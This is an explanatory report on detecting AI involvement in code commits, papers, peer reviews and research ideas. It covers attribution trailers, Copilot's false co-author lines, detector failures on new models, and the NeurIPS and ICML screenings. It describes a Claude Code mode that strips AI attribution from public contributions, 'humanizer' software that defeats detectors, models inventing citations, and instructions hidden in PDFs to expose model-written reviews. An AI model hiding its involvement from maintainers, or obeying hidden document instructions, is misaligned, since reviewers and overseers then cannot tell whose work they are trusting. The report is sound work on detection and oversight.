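Hora and Robbes inspected 500 of the commits they had attributed to agents and judged every attribution correct. If the true error rate were 0.6%, a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in twenty, so their method is clearly very precise at finding labels. But inspectors in checks like this mostly see the same label that the search found, so a commit would probably have passed even if a developer had typed the label by hand or a tool had added it by mistake.

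For the check in *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues also drew their samples from projects that had both configuration files and labelled commits, where a match is especially likely to be right. A match in a project with no other sign of an agent deserves more suspicion. Hora and Robbes, for instance, accepted any author name that contained "claude", which is also a common first name in France. This seems to have caused few errors, if any, in repositories already set up for agents, but it would cause more in a search of all of GitHub.

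### Why the counts are too low

Galster and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because their search finds only commits with a recognisable label. The same is true of the other two studies. *Agentic Much?*, for example, counts commits as human work if their developers hid the traces of AI use.

The choice of repositories and tools lowers the counts further. Both Hora and Robbes and Galster and colleagues searched for commits only in repositories where they had already found configuration files. But in *Agentic Much?*, 11.5% of all projects had labelled commits or pull requests without any such file, almost as many as the 12.1% that had files. Hora and Robbes also left Codex off their list of agents, though it would have added little to a search of author names.

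Many configured repositories contain no labelled commits. Hora and Robbes put the share at 44% and Galster and colleagues at 28%, while Robbes and colleagues found more than 40% in an earlier sample. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and hardly used it, while others may use one every day with its labels switched off, and the counts can't distinguish between them.

Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with these configuration files keep all of them out of the shared history by listing them in `.gitignore`, a file that tells Git what to leave out. That list is usually public, so it can reveal that the configuration files exist.

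The counts are a lower bound only on the number of commits in which an agent took part, not on the amount of AI-written code. A label applies to a whole commit, even if a person wrote most of it. *Agentic Much?* also counts a squashed commit as AI-assisted if it came from an AI-assisted pull request, although an agent may have been involved in only some of the original commits.

### Copilot's name on work it didn't do

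In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, credited Copilot on commits that people had written without it. Version 1.110, released in March, added an option to credit Copilot as a co-author, which was off by default, according to the news site It's FOSS. On 16 April, a member of the editor's team merged a change that turned the option on by default.

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), the release notes dated 29 April, announced that the editor would by default add a line crediting Copilot to a commit when Copilot had changed the user's files. It's FOSS reports that the line also appeared on commits by people who had Copilot disabled. After complaints, Microsoft turned the option off by default again. The notes for the next version, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), dated 6 May, don't mention the reversal, so someone relying on the release notes alone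 would think the option was still on by default.

Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the team member who merged the change said there had been no ill intent and that some customers expect the editor to label AI-generated code. One user objected that the line could make it look as if they had used an AI tool that their company hadn't approved. That user would have had little evidence to the contrary, since the commit contained the line and came from their own computer.

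False labels are also awkward to remove. A project at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, opened a ticket titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to correct a single commit. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, including its message and the identifier of the previous commit. Correcting an old message therefore changes the identifiers of all later commits, and everyone with a copy of the project has to adjust. Many projects will probably leave the false label in place.

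The false lines don't affect the three counts above, because the researchers collected their data before 16 April. Horikawa and colleagues' data runs to August 2026, but they identified Copilot by its account instead of by co-author lines, so the false lines shouldn't have added to their agent commits. Among commits from April and May 2026 with Copilot co-author lines, no pair of dates cleanly separates the affected ones from the rest, because Microsoft releases new versions gradually and some people update late. A cautious researcher would discard those co-author lines unless something else, such as a `copilot/` branch, also pointed to Copilot.

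### A mode that left labels out

Source code for Claude Code that leaked in March 2026 contained a mode for Anthropic employees that omits AI attribution from their contributions to public projects. Its stated purpose was to keep internal names from becoming public. But a tool can leave out a secret model name and still disclose that an AI helped. Without that disclosure, maintainers can't tell that they are reviewing an agent's work.

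Microsoft's mistake added labels to human work, which lowers the precision of a search that relies on labels. Anthropic's mode removed labels from AI-assisted work, which lowers the search's true positive rate and adds AI-assisted commits to the "human" examples that researchers use to train and test classifiers.

### A trailer is unauthenticated text

Both episodes were possible because Git doesn't verify that Copilot or Claude took part. The author field is hardly more reliable, since Git copies the name and email address from settings that the user can edit. When GitHub lists Claude among a project's contributors, it does so because an address associated with Claude appears in a commit.

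A pull request from an agent's own account is stronger evidence, because GitHub requires a login to open one. Forging it would require controlling the account or getting the agent to submit work it hadn't written. Even a genuine pull request may include later commits by people.

Several labels on the same work may not be independent evidence. The same program may have added a co-author line, a "Generated with" line and a branch name, or one person may have typed them all. The labels are more convincing when supported by a record that this person doesn't control, such as GitHub's log of who opened the pull request or the operator's usage logs.

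Few developers have an obvious reason to credit an AI falsely, though someone might do so to shift the blame for bad code or to make a product look more popular than it is. Removing a label is easy and has more obvious benefits where a project or employer restricts AI. A label is therefore usually good evidence that a tool took part, while its absence is weak evidence that none did. Without a label, investigators have to rely on style, which worked poorly in the tests on commits with masked labels.

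### Recording who wrote each line

A trailer can't show which lines of a commit an agent wrote. Two newer systems, Agent Trace and Git AI, are meant to record this during the work. Agent Trace is a shared format that the company behind Cursor proposed in early 2026. It links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them and marks their origin as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Git AI is a Git extension. Agents report to it which lines they wrote, and it stores this record alongside each commit.

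If CodeHelper writes lines 40 to 60 of Dana's training script and Dana then rewrites line 52, an ordinary commit trailer would credit CodeHelper on the whole commit. A line-level record could credit CodeHelper with 20 of the 21 lines and Dana with line 52. This would be an improvement for files with mixed authorship, where classifiers are poor at judging single lines. It would also give researchers better data for training and testing detectors.

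The records still depend on coding tools reporting the code they generate. Git AI doesn't examine the code to work out who wrote it, so it can miss lines that someone pastes from a chatbot or writes with an agent that doesn't report to it. If the software labels all unreported lines as human, it will mislabel these AI-written lines in a record that looks precise. Agent Trace has an "unknown" category that can prevent this error if tools use it.

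Git AI keeps its records in *Git notes*, which attach information to a commit without changing the commit's identifier, so someone can edit or delete a note without altering the commit. Git doesn't copy notes by default when people download a project, so a missing note may only mean that it wasn't downloaded.

Visual Studio Code can also keep detailed records of its agents' work. In version 1.118, Microsoft introduced an experimental feature that stores conversations, the files an agent touched and related commits in a database on the user's computer. Version 1.119 lets users export a trace of each request, including the model and the tools the agent ran, to a monitoring system. Users have to turn on both features. These records could show far more than a commit trailer, but outsiders will rarely have access to them.

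### What a signature proves

A developer can digitally sign a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the files, the message and its trailers, the author's name and the identifiers of the preceding commits. If it is valid, someone with access to the private key signed the commit, and nobody has altered it since.

A signature on a commit doesn't show who wrote the code. If a developer has set Git to sign commits automatically, commits that a coding tool makes on her computer may carry her signature too. A signature also doesn't make an attribution trailer true. A developer who signed a commit after Visual Studio Code had wrongly added Copilot's name would have signed the false trailer along with everything else. Git notes are separate from the commit, so signing the commit doesn't protect a line-level attribution record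 stored in a note.

Signing an agent's commits with its own key could provide better evidence. If only the agent's operator can use the key, a valid signature would show that the commit came through the operator's system, and nobody could produce it by typing the agent's name. But a person could still have written some of the code and given it to the agent to submit. A missing signature would prove very little, since people could copy the agent's code into their own commits.

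Ordinary editing of a project's history also breaks the chain. Squashing or reordering commits creates new ones, and the old signatures don't apply to them. When GitHub squashes a pull request on a maintainer's behalf, it signs the new commit with its own key. That signature shows where the merge took place and gives no assurance about the original authors. (The "Signed-off-by" trailer, despite its name, involves no key at all.)

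*Build attestations* cover a later stage, when a service turns source code into a finished program. The service can issue a signed statement that identifies the program, the source commit and the build steps. SLSA, a set of security standards for software, defines a common format for these statements. If an investigator trusts the service, the statement shows that the program came from that commit and that nobody substituted other code during the build.

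In machine learning, a training system could issue a similar statement linking a model's weights to the version of the script that trained it. Readers could then check whether the script published on GitHub is the one the researchers ran, which is often unclear, but they would know no more about who or what wrote it.

### Rules that require a label

Project rules can fill some of the gaps in automatic labels by covering help that no tool records, such as code a contributor copies from a chat. The Linux kernel's rule, for example, makes contributors responsible for disclosing AI help in an "Assisted-by" line, whatever their tool does by default. The same form appears outside the kernel, as in Amolith's change to Crush, which ends with "Assisted-by: Claude Sonnet 4.5 via Crush".

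Searches have to be updated as such rules change. Hora and Robbes checked only authors and co-authors, so they would have missed an "Assisted-by" line. A search for product names would also miss the kernel's newer lines, which need only contain "LLM". However, a standard line used by every project would be much easier to find than dozens of vendors' formats.

A project that requires attribution labels can't prevent contributors from leaving them out, and maintainers usually have no independent way to check. But the requirement makes leaving one out a violation, which it isn't where labels are optional, so maintainers can act on it if a session log or an admission later shows that an agent wrote the code.

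## Detecting AI-written papers and peer reviews

Conferences usually receive papers as PDFs, without the commits and trailers that can reveal the use of a coding agent. Authors may have to declare how they used AI, but organisers can rarely verify this. Screening therefore relies mostly on classifiers applied to the prose. To screen peer reviews, organisers can also plant phrases in the papers they send to reviewers.

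### How trained prose detectors work

A trained prose detector learns from examples of human and AI-written text, much as the encoders for code do. The simplest kind counts words. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built one for scientific abstracts. For each word w, they estimated a_w, the share of AI-written sentences that contain it, and h_w, the share of human sentences that do. The score of a sentence is

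Σ [ x_w log(a_w / h_w) + (1 − x_w) log((1 − a_w) / (1 − h_w)) ]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and x_w is 1 if the sentence contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose "findings" appears in 6% of AI-written sentences and 2% of human ones. A sentence with the word gains log 3, or 1.10, and a sentence without it loses 0.04. The average over all sentences determines the score of the text.

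The researchers fine-tuned their main detector, RoBERTa-base, an encoder with 125 million parameters, on human abstracts and AI rewrites of them. Unlike a detector based on word counts, an encoder can use word order and phrasing. At a 1% false positive rate, its median true positive rate on text from the same models that had supplied its training examples was 99.9%, compared with 92.9% for word counts.

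According to NeurIPS, the commercial detector Pangram handles long documents by splitting them into windows, by default of 250 to 350 words, and estimating the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote some of the text in every window.

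### When a new model arrives

Nakajima and Mizuno tested how detectors perform as companies replace their models. They collected 34,925 abstracts that PNAS, a multidisciplinary journal, had published between 2009 and 2018, and had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 of them. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model first condensed an abstract into bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract. They set every detection threshold for a 1% false positive rate, using human abstracts that no detector had trained on.

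A conference will often receive text from a model so new that nobody has collected examples of its writing. To simulate this, the researchers tested each model version with detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these detectors caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4%.

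A looser threshold helped only partly. At a 5% false positive rate, the detectors caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. The word-counting detector failed on the same two models, so the problem isn't specific to neural detectors.

How well a detector works on newer models depends on more than its age. One trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. Another, trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out nearly two years later. Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a journal that wanted to check papers from 2023 couldn't rely on a detector built only for current models.

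Four public detectors that had never trained on these abstracts, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did worse. Their best true positive rate for any model version was 30.3%.

### Why vocabulary matters

Models differ in the words they favour, which could explain why a detector works on one and fails on another. To measure the difference between two versions, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated how often each word occurred in their rewrites and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

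JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

P and Q are the word frequencies of the two versions, and M is their average. D(P‖M) is the sum of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) over all words, which grows as P moves away from M. The JSD is 0 if each word has the same frequency in both versions and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

A detector trained on one version caught fewer of another version's rewrites when the two versions were further apart. Across all 253 pairs, the rank correlation was −0.85, and it was still −0.80 after the researchers allowed for release dates, companies and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions furthest from their nearest predecessors at their own companies. By contrast, a detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time.

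The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since phrasing and punctuation may change along with it. In a small sample, for example, GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of 40 rewrites, while Llama 4 Maverick added them in none. A conference could still use the measure as a warning, by calculating it from a sample of a new model's rewrites and retesting its detector if the distance is large.

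### Running 23 detectors together

An institution could try to cover every model by running one detector for each and flagging any abstract that at least one of them flags. The false alarms then add up. If 23 detectors each flag 1% of human abstracts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human abstract is

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 20.6%

If they all made mistakes on the same abstracts, the combined rate would stay at 1%. In the study, the mistakes overlapped only partly, so the combined rate was 11.9%, or about one human-written abstract in eight. Nakajima and Mizuno compared this arrangement with two others.

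| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Median TPR, 23 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| 23 detectors, thresholds set jointly | 1.1% | 99.4% | 83.6% | 99.3% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 95.8% | 66.2% | 97.2% |

If models had rewritten 200 of 1,000 abstracts, the first screen would wrongly flag about 95 of the 800 human-written ones, and the last screen about 6. Setting the thresholds jointly looks like the best compromise, though it still misses one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Even after training on every available rewrite, the single detector missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's on average, and the result varied widely between runs.

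### Pangram's errors

The same study ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram labelled 4,999 of them fully human-written and one fully AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The true rate is very likely below about 0.11%.

Pangram achieves this partly by missing a lot of AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno also submitted 400 rewrites by each of the 23 versions and counted a miss only when Pangram classified the text as fully human-written. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, the lowest share for any version, and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the highest. The miss rate ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and averaged about 32% when weighted by the number of papers in each field.

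Lack of training data probably explains Pangram's misses on Muse-Glimmer. The NeurIPS organisers were already using the same Pangram version, 3.3.2, by early June 2026, two months before Meta released the model. But newness can't be the whole explanation, because the miss rate had no significant relation to release date across the 23 versions. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so a conference that now uses its successor would have to measure the miss rate again.

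These tests used abstracts, which are about as long as one of Pangram's default windows. A full paper contains many windows, so the detector has more chances to find AI-written text and its miss rate may be lower.

### What counts as a false positive

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) is much more critical of Pangram. The study used 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. After Gemini 3 Flash refined each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The paper describes this as a risk of false positives for people who use AI in permitted ways.

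The measurements behind the two verdicts are nearly the same.

| | Nakajima and Mizuno | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited abstracts from before ChatGPT that Pangram flagged | 1 of 5,000 | 0 of 306 |
| Model-rewritten abstracts that Pangram flagged | about 68% | 64% and 80% |
| How the study treats a flag on a rewritten abstract | correct detection | false-positive risk |

In both studies, Pangram almost never flagged text that no model had written or edited, and it flagged roughly two-thirds or more of the human abstracts that a model had rewritten. A conference that bans rewriting by models would consider those flags correct, while one that allows authors to polish their English with a model would consider many of them mistakes. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this by also reporting the same results with the labels reversed, so that the flags count as correct detections.

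Their edits were probably heavier than the headline figure suggests. Gemini's instructions were to write better and more like a person, and to change something in every abstract. They didn't limit it to correcting grammar. Many universities and journals would probably treat that as more than proofreading. Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites went further. Two people who compared 80 of them with the originals found that some had dropped qualifiers or added claims about significance.

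The NeurIPS organisers tested narrower edits. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten papers published before ChatGPT and had GPT-5.5 alter it in a dozen ways. They report that Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, even where the wording had changed substantially, and flagged the clearly forbidden ones, such as new passages written from a one-sentence plan. Pangram never flagged a passage that GPT-5.5 had completed if the model wrote 20% or less of it. This supports the view that Pangram does not flag copy-editing, but the sample is small. If Pangram flagged a quarter of such edits, it would still flag none in ten passages about one time in 18.

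Flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors used AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. They suggest that each field's style affects the scores, which did rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the field's traditional style can't explain a rate of 26.6%. Either theologians now use models more than chemists do, or their own writing has moved closer to what models produce.

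Pangram and GPTZero each caught about 4% or fewer of the rewritten abstracts after commercial "humanizer" software had disguised them. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest author who has a model polish an abstract runs a greater risk of sanctions than someone who disguises a fully AI-written one. The detection rates support this conclusion, but the study didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense.

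### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known evidence of bias is still Weixin Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment with essays by non-native speakers. The detectors they tested predate the current versions of Pangram and GPTZero, and may have made errors for different reasons than those versions do. Richer vocabulary reduced the number of flags in that experiment, whereas academic vocabulary correlated with higher scores in Karr and colleagues' data. Their data include model-written rewrites, so the correlation doesn't show how the detectors score plain or ornate writing by people.

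Pangram falsely flagged only one of 5,000 PNAS abstracts, which is somewhat reassuring because scientists from many countries publish there. But published abstracts have been edited, and a draft by a student still learning English may look quite different. Nakajima and Mizuno cite a 2026 study by Park and colleagues, which found that false positive rates on non-native academic writing change when the manuscript has been professionally edited. Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers as a group.

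The greater danger today may come from AI assistance with wording. Someone who drafts in Korean or Portuguese and has a model translate the draft has chosen the content but few of the final words. NeurIPS classed translation as "borderline permissible" in its tests. A detector that is fair to unaided writing can still flag non-native English speakers more often than native speakers, because non-native speakers have more reason to use a model for the wording.

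### The NeurIPS 2026 screening

The NeurIPS position-paper track, which publishes arguments about machine learning, required human-written papers in 2026. NeurIPS first ran the AI-text detector Pangram with its default windows, and 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%. A few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a 300-word window, so the organisers repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

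Smaller windows also make AI-written papers harder to detect. The organisers tested this on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 70%, but only seven scored at least 90%.

They then combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Outcome | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
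|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | at least 90% | none | 77 |
| Rejected | at least 80% | an author had submitted several solo papers or had another paper rejected under the policy | 79 |
| Rejected | at least 50% | authors denied using AI or declared no use | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | none | 123 |

The first three groups make up the 178 rejections, 18.4% of the track. Of these, 101 fall under a rule with a further condition, although some probably scored high enough to fail without it. The conditions are statistically justified if people who submit several solo papers use AI more often, because a flag at any given score is then more likely to be correct for their papers. But honest, prolific authors also face a stricter test than everyone else.

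The false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean less than one wrongly flagged paper among 969, applies to papers written without AI, but the track allowed copy-editing. The relevant error is therefore flagging a paper that a person wrote and a model only edited, and the main evidence on that error is the ten short passages. The organisers' control papers from 2022 were also tested with the default windows, while the decisions used smaller ones. Mistakes are unlikely in the first group, because a lightly edited paper would have to look AI-written almost throughout to reach the threshold of 90% of windows. The decisions on the 22 papers in the third group are the least secure.

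### Objections and appeals

One rejected author argued that Pangram was uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's chairs. The scores ranged from 24% to 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a brief summary of the complaint. The author accepted that these scores don't show the chairs had used AI. They also don't show that the detector was wrong, because we don't know how those papers were written. None of the scores would have led to rejection by itself under the rules above, but they suggest that mid-range scores are common among researchers in good standing, which is another reason to doubt the 50% threshold.

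BestHub's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes circular reasoning in the process. A high score leads the organisers to disbelieve the author's declaration, and they then use the disbelieved declaration to justify the rejection. This criticism fits the third group. Under the published thresholds, if two papers each score 60%, an author who truthfully said she didn't use AI has her paper rejected, while one who admitted using it does not. The declaration made no difference for the papers rejected at 90%.

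The 178 authors could not normally appeal. The other 123 had until 15 June to show an online version history with three checkpoints: the paper before AI, the paper just after the heaviest AI edits, and the submitted text. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no substantive content and that a person had checked the result. NeurIPS said it would consider equivalent evidence, which matters because researchers who write offline and save over old drafts may have no such history, however little AI they used.

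The organisers concede that careful and careless uses of AI often look the same from outside. They argue that authors who rely heavily on AI should have to prove how they used it, since reviewers would otherwise have to check text that its authors may not have checked themselves. The argument is reasonable for authors who did use AI heavily, but the same burden falls on anyone the detector wrongly flags.

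### Papers written by research agents

Some AI systems can run experiments and write the paper about them, but few studies have tested detectors on such papers. The ten ChatGPT position papers are fairly similar, but they report no experiments. Karr and colleagues also had Gemini write new abstracts from the text of each article, and Pangram detected about 97% of them, well above its rate for refined abstracts. This matches what Perrone and Romano found for news and stories.

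A paper written entirely by an agent should be among the easier cases to detect, provided the detector recognises the underlying model. If the agent ran on something like Muse-Glimmer, Pangram might miss most of the text. A flag also wouldn't show whether the agent had done the research or only written up a person's results.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, the company that makes the detector, scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them, or roughly 1%. Each of those papers had passed at least three reviewers. Some citations had a made-up author, title or journal, or a link that led nowhere. Others mixed the titles and authors of several real papers.

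Invented references have a great advantage over style scores because anyone can look them up. According to Fortune, a GPTZero staff member checked every flagged citation by hand. Checking references also doesn't depend on which model wrote the text or on how the author writes English.

An invented reference is uncertain evidence that a model wrote the paper. People copy citations carelessly and get years, titles and initials wrong, so a blended or slightly altered entry could be human error. A plausible title by a nonexistent author in a nonexistent journal is much harder to explain without a model. Running the same scan on papers from before ChatGPT would show how often people produce such entries unaided. Even a clear case proves only that a model supplied the reference, since the author may have written everything else and asked a chatbot to fill in the bibliography.

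Conferences can penalize faults that reviewers can verify, without deciding whether AI wrote the paper. ICLR treats invented references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them, whether a person or a model produced them. As a test for AI use, this rule would miss a lot, because an author can check the bibliography and remove invented references, and models that look up real papers may not invent any.

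### Phrases planted for reviewers

ICML 2026 used a different method for peer reviews, based on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The conference hid an instruction in each PDF to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the review usually contained the phrases.

ICML reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A. The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers under Policy A had used a model. They came from 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used a model in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed those 51 from the reviewer pool.

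Authors had to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 held that role for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected those 497 papers. An early version of the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues wrongly gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506.

### Why false positives are rare

Rao and colleagues point out that a detector that relies on style would falsely flag every review by a person whose natural style includes a telltale feature. They therefore have the organisers randomly choose the phrases the detector looks for, independently of anything the reviewer does. This way, a person who writes exactly like a model is no more likely to match than anyone else.

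The number of possible phrases has to be large because a conference checks so many reviews. An early design by Rao and colleagues planted one of 1,200 possible opening phrases. A human review would match its assigned opening by chance at most once in 1,200 times, but across 10,000 human reviews that could still produce up to about eight false matches on average. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks. To keep the chance of even one false accusation at 1%, each check would need an error rate of one in a million. A match on one of 1,200 phrases can't meet that standard, so the test would never flag any review. Rao and colleagues devised a more efficient test for such cases.

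ICML chose its two phrases from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs. The chance of a false match is somewhat higher than one in 14 billion, because an ordinary review may contain several phrases from the list. If a human-written review contains five, they form ten pairs, and the chance that the organisers picked one of those pairs is about one in 1.4 billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the number implied by ICML's percentages, the chance of any false match would be about 0.00006. The organisers' figure for the reviews under Policy A, 0.0001, is of the same order of magnitude.

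In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues found no false positives among 28,028 ICLR reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024, which is consistent with the theory. At ICML, a person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only reporting it.

The guarantee depends on choosing the phrases at random, so it may not hold for every conference that hides instructions. NeurIPS 2026 also planted phrases, including "The claims of the paper", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the version of her own paper sent to reviewers. If every paper carried the same phrases, the false positive rate would depend on how often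 people write them, and "The claims of the paper" is ordinary English. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, so it may have undisclosed safeguards.

### Why nobody knows the misses

In experiments by Rao and colleagues, an invented citation appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews on average, and more than 94% of the reviews containing it still had it after another model paraphrased them. The experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shortly before the ICML deadline, the organisers tested current models and found that most followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

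Those rates apply to a reviewer who submits the whole PDF and copies out the answer. Someone who asks a model about a paper and then writes the review herself will probably leave no phrase, although Policy A banned that use too. Reviewers can also notice the instruction or edit the text, and the method was public knowledge for nearly all of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless uses. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate the true positive rate without knowing how the other reviewers worked.

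A comparison with ICLR shows how much the method matters. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated. Pangram labelled nearly all reviews from 2022 fully human-written. ICML's 1% counts only violations that left both phrases in the review, and the ban applied to only some reviewers, so the figure is poor evidence that ICML's reviewers used AI less.

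### The case against planted phrases

Critics mostly accept that the method identifies AI use but object to its effects. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, said of the NeurIPS prompts that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Atito told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame for problems with the whole system. After the ICML rejections, Zhengzhong Tu predicted that they would "demotivate" reviewers, according to Intelligibberish's *ICML Rejects 497 Papers After Catching Reviewers Using AI Through Hidden Watermarks*.

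The prompts can also hurt innocent authors. Auer converts some papers to Word files, which made the hidden text in one of them visible. He thought the authors were trying to manipulate reviewers and initially rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection when he found prompts in a second one. He suspects that other reviewers have made the same mistake. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who report the prompts not to penalise the papers, but that doesn't help if a reviewer marks a paper down without asking.

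ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper by a reviewer who breaks the policy, whatever its merit, so a student co-author could lose a year's work because of a senior colleague's review. The rule was public in advance, and the ICML review form required reviewers to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood the penalty. This makes the penalty easier to justify to the reviewer than to the student, who may have had no influence over how the colleague worked.

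Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, replies that it is workable and caught hundreds of people breaking a rule they had accepted. He told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Shah is defending his own project, so his account of its popularity needs independent confirmation. The strongest point in his favor is that reviewers who wanted to use a language model could have asked for Policy B, and no one who did so had a paper rejected for using one as that policy allowed.

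## Detecting AI-generated research ideas and experiment designs

A research idea can stay the same even when all of its wording changes. Suppose a student gets an idea for a new training method from a model and explains it to her supervisor, who then writes it up from memory. A prose detector would correctly classify the text as human-written, even though the idea came from the model. A detector for ideas would have to rely on something in the proposal itself, such as the kind of solution it offers, rather than the wording.

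### Restating the same ideas

*The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) tested whether classifiers can distinguish AI-generated research ideas from human ones. The human ideas came from 846 papers at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The papers were published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the ideas were human. Language models extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper, leaving out the solution. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then proposed their own solutions, one for each problem.

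The researchers had models rewrite these texts before giving them to the classifiers, because the style of a published paper would have been too easy to recognise. In stage 1, a model summarised both the paper's opening pages and the generated idea in three paragraphs. In stages 2 to 5, models restated the previous version as a general paraphrase, a plain account for non-experts, a brief summary or a detailed technical explanation. These models were told not to add, remove or alter any idea.

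The table gives the macro F1 of four classifiers, each trained and tested on the same stage. Half the ideas came from humans, so guessing would score about 50.

| Classifier | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird, also given the research problem | 92.3 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| Stella, also given the research problem | 91.8 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 58.5 |
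| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
| T5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.9 |

BigBird, an encoder that can read long texts, scored highest at every stage, but its stage 5 score was much closer to chance than to its original score. Training it on all five stages together raised its stage 5 score only to 64.9. Accounts written for non-experts were the hardest to classify, with an average F1 about three points below the overall average.

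If BigBird misclassified human and model-generated ideas at the same rate at stage 5, it correctly flagged about 63% of the model-generated ideas and wrongly flagged about 37% of the human ones. At those rates, about one flag in ten would be correct in a collection where 6% of the ideas came from models.

### Ideas or vocabulary?

The same model summarised both the human idea and the AI idea in each pair, so the classifiers never saw a sentence written by a person and couldn't simply separate human prose from model prose. This was a sensible control, but a summary keeps some of the vocabulary of its source. Even logistic regression, a simple method that adds up evidence from individual words, reached 77% at stage 1. Words such as "hybrid", "adaptive", "dynamically" and "advanced" pointed to a model's idea.

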